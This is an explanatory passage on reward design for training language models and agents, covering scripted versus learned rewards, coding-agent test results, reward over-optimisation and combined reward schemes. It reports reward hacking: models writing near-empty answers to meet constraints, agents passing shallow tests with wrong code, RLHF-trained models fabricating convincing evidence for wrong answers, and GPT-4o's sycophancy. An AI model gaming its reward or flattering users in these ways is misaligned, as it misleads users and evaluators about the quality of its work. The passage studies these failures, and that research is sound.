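Language models, not people, rated the quality of all these answers. In the training experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol scored answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. Depth and creativity usually take more words, and the constraint reward had cut the smallest model's average answer from 485 tokens to 152. People in a hurry might mark down the shorter answers less than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so the size of the decline in quality is uncertain.

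The published examples strongly suggest a decline. One user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list marked with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. The model trained on constraints alone marked each of the four words with "!?!?" but defined none of them. Another user asked for an explanation of a piece of code that didn't use any word more than five times, and the model answered only "config".

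In the second example, the original model had already passed the check with a good explanation, so training didn't have to make the answer worse to satisfy the constraint. Across all the answers that met their constraints both before and after training, quality still fell by 1.26 points. The model seems to have learned a general habit of saying little, which is a safe way to satisfy many rules about form, and used it even when it didn't need to.

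### When the constraint reward did little harm

The damage varied widely between models. Yoon and colleagues also tested them on three benchmarks that split a request into separate requirements, including some about content. Models trained on constraints alone beat their original versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons, and 6 of those 14 came from one model, the larger Qwen3 with written reasoning. The table gives two of the measures. AdvancedIF reports the percentage of answers that meet every item on an expert-written list, and the ComplexBench utility score covers whether answers are useful and factual.

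| Model | AdvancedIF, before → after | Utility, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 18.1 → 12.4 | 51.1 → 40.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B with reasoning | 23.9 → 23.6 | 54.9 → 50.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 30.9 → 29.0 | 60.3 → 52.6 |
| Qwen3 4B with reasoning | 41.1 → 44.6 | 63.3 → 62.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 27.7 → 28.4 | 58.9 → 50.0 |

Rewarding the 4B model with reasoning by a program raised its first score by 3.5 points and left the second almost unchanged, though its quality rating on IFBench fell. Among the Qwen3 models, larger models and those with reasoning lost less utility. Size alone doesn't protect a model, since Tülu 3 is the largest of the five and lost almost nine points.

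A likely reason is that some models can meet the constraints and still answer in full. Suppose a weak model meets a constraint in 10% of its full answers and 60% of its one-line answers. Training on the constraint will push it towards one-line answers. If a stronger model meets the constraint in 90% of its full answers, shortening them can add little to its reward. The study's results by type of constraint fit this explanation, because quality fell most on rules about individual words, which were hardest for the original models. The comparison between models is less certain, because the researchers trained the 4B reasoning model for three passes through the data instead of four and used a higher learning rate for both reasoning models.

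CALIF itself is further evidence that a reward doesn't need human verdicts on the training answers to preserve helpfulness. It beat the original models in 40 of the 45 comparisons. It isn't a purely scripted reward, though, because the likelihoods come from a network that learned from human writing. (A bonus based on another language model's verdict, one of several ways to mix rewards, usually gave higher quality but satisfied fewer constraints.)

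### Tests and maintainers

Software tests may be the most important scripted reward for language models. A coding agent receives a description of a bug or missing feature and edits the project's files, and a program then runs tests on the result. These tests check something programmers value, so criterion mismatch should be smaller than with ROUGE or a count of numbers. Whether it is small enough depends on what else the project's maintainers require.

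In *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Without seeing the tests, the agent produced changes that passed all of them 38% of the time. METR researchers then read 15 of its attempts and judged that the projects could not have accepted any of them as they were.

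Only 4 of those 15 had passed the tests, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if half of all passing attempts were acceptable, all four would be rejected one time in 16. The faults are more informative than the count. All four passing attempts lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests missed. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a passing attempt, compared with an average of 1.3 hours to do the original task.

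In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR improved on this by having four project maintainers review 296 changes by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting it.) The changes were to the maintainers' own projects, and the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with tests to check the fixes. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which removed one of the main faults found in 2025.

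The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers still averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points without it. Even allowing for their inconsistency, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

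METR's comparison provides the measurement missing from the Playhouse results, because a program and people judged the same attempts at the same tasks. The difference between their judgments is almost entirely criterion mismatch. For its main figures, METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. When it checked 27 issues, it found only one where the tests had rejected a valid change. The check was small, and if the tests reject valid changes more often than that, the true gap is smaller.

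Some rejections were about style and the project's conventions, but others were for changes that broke other code or didn't fix the reported problem, faults the tests should have caught. METR points out that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the change after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figures may not describe current agents.

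The gap also depends on the kind of work. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) included 70 refactoring tasks, where a programmer reorganises code without changing what it does. Judged by tests alone, every model would have passed 60–80% of these tasks. When a language model graded the same work against requirements written by software engineers, the pass rates were about 15 to 40 percentage points lower. Tests can confirm that the program still behaves as before, but an agent can pass them even if it builds the new structure and leaves the old code in place, which defeats the purpose of the task.

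### Larger patches and accepted patches

Agents also tend to change more lines than human programmers do. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) checked whether the additional lines were needed in patches (sets of edits) from 18 recent models. They undid each block of edited code separately and reran the tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded.

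On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human programmer. Most of the additional edits were new tests (61%) or documentation (13%), which reviewers often want. In recent agents' patches that passed the tests, an average of 11% of the blocks of code were unneeded, compared with 14% for human programmers.

The measure has the same weakness as the reward, because it relies on the tests to decide which code is needed. When Goel and colleagues also counted a block as needed if removing it undid a change in behaviour that the human programmer had made too, the agents went from 2.3 points better than people to 4.5 points worse. Much of the human code that had looked unneeded had a purpose that no test covered.

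Acceptance by a maintainer isn't a perfect standard either. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied changes that agents claimed would make software faster, and re-ran 30 that maintainers had accepted. Of these, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 delivered less than claimed, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the software's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. Acceptance depended more on the agent's record in that project than on the content of the change. Maintainers, like the τ-bench customers who couldn't see the database, can judge only what is visible to them at the time.

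### Whether training on tests caused the faults

This evidence shows that tests don't fully measure a trained agent's work, but it doesn't show that using tests as a reward made the work worse. METR's 2025 report raises that possibility only as a hypothesis, suggesting that RLVR may make agents better at work a program can check than at work it can't.

Training on a reward that ignores some quality of the work won't necessarily reduce that quality. In the IFBench experiment, short answers made the constraints easier to satisfy, so training encouraged the model to drop the explanation. Leaving out documentation doesn't help code pass its tests, so an agent trained on tests might get better at programming while documenting its work as badly as before. METR's 15 attempts hint at this, since formatting and documentation problems were about as common in the attempts that passed as in those that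 failed, but only four passed, which is too few to settle the question.

Later models in METR's 2026 study also scored higher with maintainers, and much of the improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality. The maintainers' scores may have risen more slowly than the test scores, but METR considers the evidence for this weak. The difference shrank when METR included only models that had been the best of their time. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than the Claude models. If the companies all train on tests, something else in their training must explain these differences.

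Some faults that look like a problem with the reward may come from the range of training tasks. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of already-fixed bugs. The right response was to leave the code alone, but the agents edited it in 35–65% of cases. The researchers think this probably comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change, but they did not train any agents to test this.

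If Gloaguen and colleagues are right that this is a gap in instruction coverage, a program could help fill it. Their own program checked whether an agent had left the code alone, not counting changes to tests and comments. The same check could provide a reward if the training tasks included bugs that no longer exist.

Instructions alone also changed the agents' behaviour. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 mini to reproduce the bug first and to make no changes if it was already fixed, it correctly left the code alone in 88.5% of cases, up from 60.5%. Telling it only to reproduce the bug lowered the figure to 47.5%. So the agent could often detect that the bug was gone, but it needed explicit permission to make no changes. The fuller instruction made results worse when an earlier patch had fixed a bug only partly or wrongly. The code still needed a change in these cases, but the agent made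 none in 94% of them, up from 77%.

To test the effect of the reward directly, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same software issues, rewarding one copy based on tests alone and the other based on both tests and maintainers' verdicts. Maintainers would then review changes from both copies and the original model without knowing which was which. If they rejected passing changes from the copy trained on tests alone more often than the original model's, the training would have caused the faults, but not if they rejected both equally often. No published study appears to have made this comparison for coding agents as of October 2026.

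## Where learned rewards do worse than scripted ones

Word counts and unit tests leave out part of what people want from an answer or a piece of code, but in many video games the computed score is exactly what players are trying to raise. A learned reward can at best imitate that score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used tasks like these to measure how much worse an agent does when it learns from people's comparisons and never sees the score.

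### Human feedback against the true score

The researchers trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. People, mostly contractors, watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and picked the clip in which better things happened. A reward model learned from these choices while the agent trained. For comparison, some agents trained directly on the true score, and others trained on comparisons from a program that always picked the higher-scoring clip.

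The program's comparisons help to separate two causes of worse performance. If agents trained on these comparisons do worse than agents trained on the score, the loss comes from having to reconstruct a reward from comparisons. If agents trained on human comparisons do worse still, the further loss comes from people's mistakes, their disagreements or the uneven pace of their work.

On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true score. People's comparisons were at least half as efficient as the program's, and sometimes equally efficient. The Atari games were harder. In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents improved a lot but never matched those trained on the score, even when the comparisons came from the program, so human error can't explain the gap. On most games, agents trained on about 5,500 comparisons from people did about as well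 as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number from the program. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

People did better than the program in two cases. One was teaching Ant, a simulated robot, to walk. The researchers had told people to prefer clips of it standing upright, and this helped it learn more than the scripted reward's bonus for staying upright did. The other was Enduro, a driving game that rewards players for passing other cars. An agent that drives at random seldom passes any, so it rarely earns a reward to learn from. People tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their choices beat the one trained on the score.

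In both cases, people did better because they gave the agent useful feedback before it reached the goal. They didn't do better by having a better idea of the goal, since the researchers measured success by the true reward. A better scripted reward or learning algorithm might do the same. In Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did only about as well as another algorithm, DQN, trained on the score alone.

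The comparison with people is also less certain than the rest of the study. Each result from human feedback comes from a single training run, while the others average three or five. The researchers also removed the penalty for using large forces at the joints from the robots' original rewards, because a program can measure those forces but people can't see them in a video. A robot trained only on people's opinions of its videos could therefore wear out its motors without losing any reward.

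### Over-optimisation

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the reward model then sometimes learned only part of the score. The agent became very good at not losing points but didn't try to win any, so the same rally went on forever. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to nine games and added human demonstrations. This beat imitation in seven of the games, but some agents again exploited the learned reward.

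Training favours behaviour that the reward model scores highly, including behaviour it scores too highly. Beyond some point, this leads to over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure levels off or falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Tracking the true quality of answers throughout training would have required a very large number of human judgements, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised answers against a small model and used the gold model to check whether the answers were really improving.

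They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original, the gold scores followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

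Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method, and a larger $\beta$ means that over-optimisation does more damage. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-$n$ and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their scores peaked at a larger $d$ and reached a higher value. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

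An invented example uses best-of-$n$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. Its KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, and $d$ is the square root of that. Choosing the best of 6 answers gives $d \approx 0.98$ and a gain of 0.74. Choosing from 147 gives the peak, $d = 2$ and a gain of 1. Choosing from about 22,000 gives $d = 3$ and a gain of only 0.75, so nearly all the additional computing makes the answers worse.

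Individual questions don't follow such a smooth curve. One prompt in the study was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, the small reward model chose "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model at 0.48. From 100, it chose an answer about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. From 30,000, it chose an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. Most people would probably prefer the sponge, but the experiment only measures how far one model departs from another and leaves out any difference between the labels and what people want.

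Random errors in the reward model aren't enough to explain the fall in quality. Suppose the learned score is the true score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected true score of an answer with learned score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise varies as much as the true score, an answer that scores 2 is worth 1 on average, and one that scores 4 is worth 2. A higher score therefore still means a better answer on average, though the gain is smaller than it looks. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in true score mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping.

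Liu and colleagues explain that penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point discourages it from exploiting such weaknesses. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty worked much like stopping training early, because it didn't raise the gold score at any given distance from the starting point, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality.

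### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but found no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy is allowed, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain over the original policy is then at most

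$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The best of $N$ random draws from a normal distribution is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ above average when $N$ is large. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a prompt, so the data can't identify anything much better than the best of those. Once $K$ exceeds $\ln(2pM)$, the data can't reliably guide further optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons raises this limit on $K$ by only about 0.7.

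The researchers tested this with a gold model of 70 billion weights and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). The best gold score each reward model could reach grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40%. But $\ln M$ fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model, so the experiments support slow growth more firmly than they support the exact formula. The researchers chose or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, without training any policies or using human labels.

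A program that computes exactly the right condition doesn't have this limit. An agent can train on the score in Pong indefinitely, and a higher score still means better play. But a program that computes only part of what people want can be over-optimised in the same way as a reward model, as happened with the language models that learned to meet the constraints while writing almost nothing.

The main defence for a learned reward is to collect new judgements as the agent changes. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would raise the final score by $\beta d \ln k$. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round and that the distances covered in each round sum to the total. The Playhouse agents got better at building towers after a second round of feedback, which is consistent with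 this calculation, although that round may also have included more varied requests.

### Judgements that stay close to the agent

The Playhouse reward models need new ratings for the same reason, and *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this kind of annotation "expensive, dynamic, and local". A program that measures the distance from the duck to the shelf may use the wrong distance limit, but it works equally well for a beginner, an expert or an agent that moves at random, so it doesn't need updating as the agent changes.

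Raters also tend to judge what is happening at the moment, which the Playhouse team warns could produce short-sighted agents. Christiano and colleagues' instructions encouraged such judgements by telling people to consider only what happened in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. In a two-second clip of a chess game, giving up a queen looks like a terrible mistake, even if it forces a win ten moves later. A scripted reward for winning would credit the sacrifice as part of a won game, but it gives the agent no help until the game is over, a weakness that people overcame in Enduro.

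The learned reward also improved the Playhouse agents' language less than their movement. The team didn't test why, but it gave language a much smaller weight in its reinforcement learning, which may be part of the reason. The result therefore doesn't show that people are worse at judging answers than actions, and a learned reward clearly improved InstructGPT's written answers. The Playhouse team suggests borrowing ideas from research on dialogue agents.

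### When people approve of wrong answers

A reward model that predicts people's judgements perfectly can still be a bad reward if people approve of the wrong things. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes this worse, using tasks with known correct answers to compare what people approved of with what was right.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. In the programming task, experienced student programmers had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

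| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model for general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. In all three cases, approval rose while correctness barely changed. In the first, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The trained models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often when they defended a wrong answer.

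The programming result isn't evidence against learned rewards, although the paper labels it RLHF. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model for programs, so they used a scripted reward that ran the two easiest tests for each problem. They had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests, and the scripted reward matched people's verdicts almost as well as those verdicts matched each other. After training, the model's incorrect programs could pass every test that an evaluator wrote. The model had learned to satisfy a shallow check, and it probably would have done so even if a reward model had learned that check from people.

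The researchers also trained models directly on correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This favours scripted rewards where a full set of tests or a reliable stored answer is available. It also suggests the problem came from what the rewards measured, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The large increases in the table are no longer a reliable estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found major bugs in the study's code which, they argue, made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claim. They did not rerun the other experiments, and they don't dispute that training for human approval gives a model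 an incentive to mislead.

A widely used product provides better evidence of the general problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. In a follow-up post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, because users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly.

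OpenAI had changed several things at once, so this explanation is the company's judgement, not the result of a controlled experiment. Its checks before the full release also missed the problem. Users in trials seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. A trial that measures only whether users like a model can't reveal that it has learned to please them at their expense. Detecting that requires measuring something other than immediate approval, such as whether the advice was true or what happened to people who followed it.

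### Rewards from consequences

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, make this argument more generally in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They object that language models mostly learn from human "prejudgement", where a person rates an answer without seeing what it leads to. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy whose value its raters don't recognise, because they will mark it down. Silver and Sutton would instead base rewards on measurable consequences. An agent that helps someone get fit might be rewarded for changes in the person's heart rate and sleep, and one that teaches Spanish might be rewarded for the student's exam results.

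Some of the evidence from software supports scripted rewards. Qi and colleagues found that maintainers sometimes approve changes that are supposed to make software faster but don't. Timing the program gives a better reward for speed than asking someone to read the code.

But somebody still has to choose which consequences count. A fitness agent rewarded for heart rate and sleep loses no reward if its user injures a knee, unless someone included injuries. A Spanish-teaching agent rewarded for exam results may neglect conversation. This is the same difficulty as choosing a distance for "near", and measuring real events doesn't remove it. Silver and Sutton partly accept this, since they propose that user feedback should help determine which measurements the reward uses. The reward then depends on human judgement again, and users may reward the agent for pleasing them.

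Their argument is about when people judge, not whether they should. They count a person's report that a cake tasted good as a consequence, because the person has eaten the cake. By that standard, the Playhouse raters were not giving pure prejudgements, because they watched the duck reach the shelf before they marked it as progress. For a request like "put the duck near me", the main consequence is whether the person is satisfied, which no sensor in the simulated house measures.

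### Tasks that favour each reward

A scripted reward works better than a learned one when a program can measure the result and the measurement is close to what people want. Its advantage is larger when success comes long after the actions that caused it, or when a rater couldn't see it, as with the speed of a program or the forces in a robot's joints. The advantage also grows if the agent trains for a very long time, because a small error in a reward model does more harm the harder the agent optimises against it.

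A learned reward works better than a scripted one when people can recognise success but can't write a rule for it. Christiano and colleagues used 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They did not know how to write a reward that would produce the same movement. Most tasks that setters give in the Playhouse are like this. A tower of white objects or a row of tissues is easy to recognise, and the whole attempt fits in a short video.

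Neither scripted nor learned rewards are reliable when a program can't check the result and a person can't judge it in the time available. For example, a reader with three minutes may miss the mistakes in a long report on an unfamiliar subject, and a program can check the report's length and format but not its conclusions. Better raters, such as experts, people with more time or people who look again after the consequences are known, would help more here than a different kind of reward.

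## Training with both kinds of reward

If a user asks a language model to "Summarise this contract in under 100 words for my landlord", a program can count the words, but someone has to read the summary to judge whether it is accurate and would make sense to a landlord. Developers of language models therefore combine scripted and learned rewards. They can choose the reward by type of task, score the same answer with both a program and a judge, write a checklist for each request, or add a reward based on users' reactions.

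### Different rewards for different tasks

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the simplest way to combine the two kinds of reward, as well as a model trained on scripted rewards alone. DeepSeek trained that model, R1-Zero, first. The company started from a model that had only learned to predict text, and skipped the usual stage of imitating good answers. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, logic or programming. One program rewarded correct results, and another rewarded answers that put the reasoning between the required markers. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

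R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, partly because it mixed English and Chinese. The underlying model had learned both languages, and neither reward depended on whether a person could follow the reasoning, which is a criterion mismatch. R1-Zero was also weak at writing and open questions. Its training had left these out, which is a gap in instruction coverage.

DeepSeek addressed both faults in its next model, R1, which it trained in four stages:

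1. The model imitated thousands of examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style.
2. It trained on reasoning tasks with scripted rewards. A new one measured the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language.
3. It imitated a larger set of answers, about 800,000 according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). These included both reasoning and other tasks, such as writing.
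4. It trained on all kinds of request. Programs scored the reasoning questions, and reward models scored the rest.

The language reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly less accurate. It was also scripted, so a second scripted reward partly made up for what the first one missed.

DeepSeek trained the reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers labeled by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than by people. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. The company also matched the lengths of winning and losing answers so that the reward model wouldn't simply learn to score long ones higher.

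DeepSeek used these learned rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked over-optimisation. It did not use reward models for reasoning tasks for the same reason.

These are the scores after each stage:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1 after stage 1 (imitation) | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
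| R1 after stage 2 (scripted rewards) | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| R1 after stage 3 (imitation) | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 after stage 4 (both rewards) | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

AlpacaEval and ArenaHard consist mostly of open requests, and a language model judges each answer against another model's. The scripted rewards in stage 2 raised mathematics scores a lot but barely changed scores on these two benchmarks. Stage 4 raised both benchmark scores by a wide margin, but it introduced general requests and learned rewards together, so we can't tell from the table how much each contributed. The ArenaHard result is also partly circular, because DeepSeek-V3 had labelled the reward model's training pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format. R1 had in effect been trained for that kind of judge.

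DeepSeek published this recipe in January 2025, and developers may do things differently now.

### Training on one reward, then the other

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled comparison at Meta. Each run started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For mathematics, a program compared the model's answer with a stored one. For requests that people had typed to ChatGPT, a reward model scored the answers.

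| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat requests only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

Training on chat requests alone left the model worse at mathematics than when it started. Training on mathematics first didn't prevent this, because the later chat training erased the gain. Training on both together kept nearly all of the gain. This supports DeepSeek's decision to keep the mathematics rewards in its final stage.

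Lanchantin and colleagues also conclude that combining the rewards improves answers to open requests. The "both together" row is weak evidence, because that model had up to 50,000 chat prompts and the chat-only model had 1,000. The "chat, then mathematics" row is better evidence. That model was trained on no additional chat prompts, yet its AlpacaEval score rose from 62.8 to 71.9. The researchers suspect the score rose because AlpacaEval includes some mathematics and programming questions.

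Like the Playhouse experiment, this study changed the reward and the requests together. It didn't train any model on mathematics questions with the reward model, so we can't tell whether the chat-only model lost its mathematical ability because of the reward or because it was no longer trained on mathematics.

Choosing the reward by task also leaves each request with only one kind of reward. The contract request would go to the reward model, so no program would count the words.

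### A program and a judge on the same answer

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, split up the request itself. Code checks the "hard" constraints, which cover length, format and keywords. A language model that reasons before it answers, QwQ-32B, judges the "soft" ones, such as content and style. Each check returns 1 if the answer meets all the constraints of its kind and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average:

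$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(R_{\text{code}} + R_{\text{judge}}\big)$$

The judge works from written instructions and what it learned in its earlier training. Nobody trained it on people's ratings of these answers, so it isn't a reward model in the sense used so far.

Peng and colleagues first checked how often each method could pick the answer that followed the instructions better:

| Method | Hard constraint broken | Soft constraint broken | Overall |
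|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Judge only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Both | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

The judge was particularly bad at checking length and keywords, which code checks easily. Combining the two methods helps because they fail on different things, but together they were still wrong about 40% of the time.

To build the training set, the researchers took existing answers and had a language model list constraints that each answer already met. This produces few impossible requests. It may also discourage the evasive answers that Yoon and colleagues found when they rewarded only form, because constraints taken from a full answer often describe its content. Their likelihood bonus, CALIF, addresses the same problem without a judge. The training set has about 22,000 requests, with an average of 6.2 constraints each, and more than three-quarters of the constraints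 are soft.

Peng and colleagues trained two models, an early version of Tülu 3 that had learned only by imitation and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On IFEval, a set of requests whose constraints a program can check, the Tülu model's score rose from 68.4 to 84.5, and the distilled model's rose from 59.9 to 75.6.

The training data had only five types of constraint, but scores also rose on most of the other types in IFEval. The data was entirely in English, with one request per conversation, yet the Tülu model improved from 40.3 to 54.0 on the third turn of a multilingual test.

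Scores on general benchmarks mostly held steady or improved. The Tülu model rose from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval and from 78.8 to 83.4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The distilled model gained 3 points on GSM8K but lost about 1 point on AlpacaEval. The researchers' statement that general abilities are unaffected is therefore roughly right, but the Tülu model's large AlpacaEval gain may not be typical, because its starting score was very low.

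They also retrained the Tülu model with parts of the reward missing. CFBench, in the last column, covers a wide range of constraints:

| Reward | IFEval | CFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 63.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, judge for soft ones | 84.5 | 72.0 |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 70.0 |
| Judge for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 59.0 |

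When code alone supplied the reward, the model got better at IFEval and worse at CFBench, which resembles what Yoon and colleagues found. Most of the gain came from the judge, and using code for the hard constraints added only 2 or 3 points. The choice of judge mattered more. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, a larger model that doesn't reason first, the IFEval score was 76.9.

Good judges can be slow. QwQ-32B took about 180 seconds to judge each batch on eight processors, or roughly 80% of the training time. The researchers trained a smaller judge on 130,000 of QwQ-32B's verdicts. The smaller judge took about 120 seconds per batch on one processor, and the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval.

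### A checklist for each request

In another approach, a language model writes a list of yes-or-no questions, often called a checklist or rubric, for each request. A second model, the verifier, answers each question about the response. The reward is the share of questions answered yes, similar to the reward Yoon and colleagues used, which was the share of constraints met.

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) tested this method at the AI company Cohere. Suppose a user wants exactly three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". An answer with four bullet points that met the other two requirements would earn two-thirds of the reward, whereas an all-or-nothing verdict would give it zero. Partial credit helps a model that rarely gets everything right, but it also rewards answers that a strict reader would reject.

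Checklists can also make an unreliable verifier more useful. Dash and colleagues compared the verdicts of GPT-OSS-20B with those of a program that had access to the real constraints. When GPT-OSS-20B graded each answer as a whole, it passed 47.7% of the correct answers and 33.8% of the incorrect ones. When it graded one requirement at a time, it passed 87.3% of the requirements that the answer met and 28.3% of those it missed.

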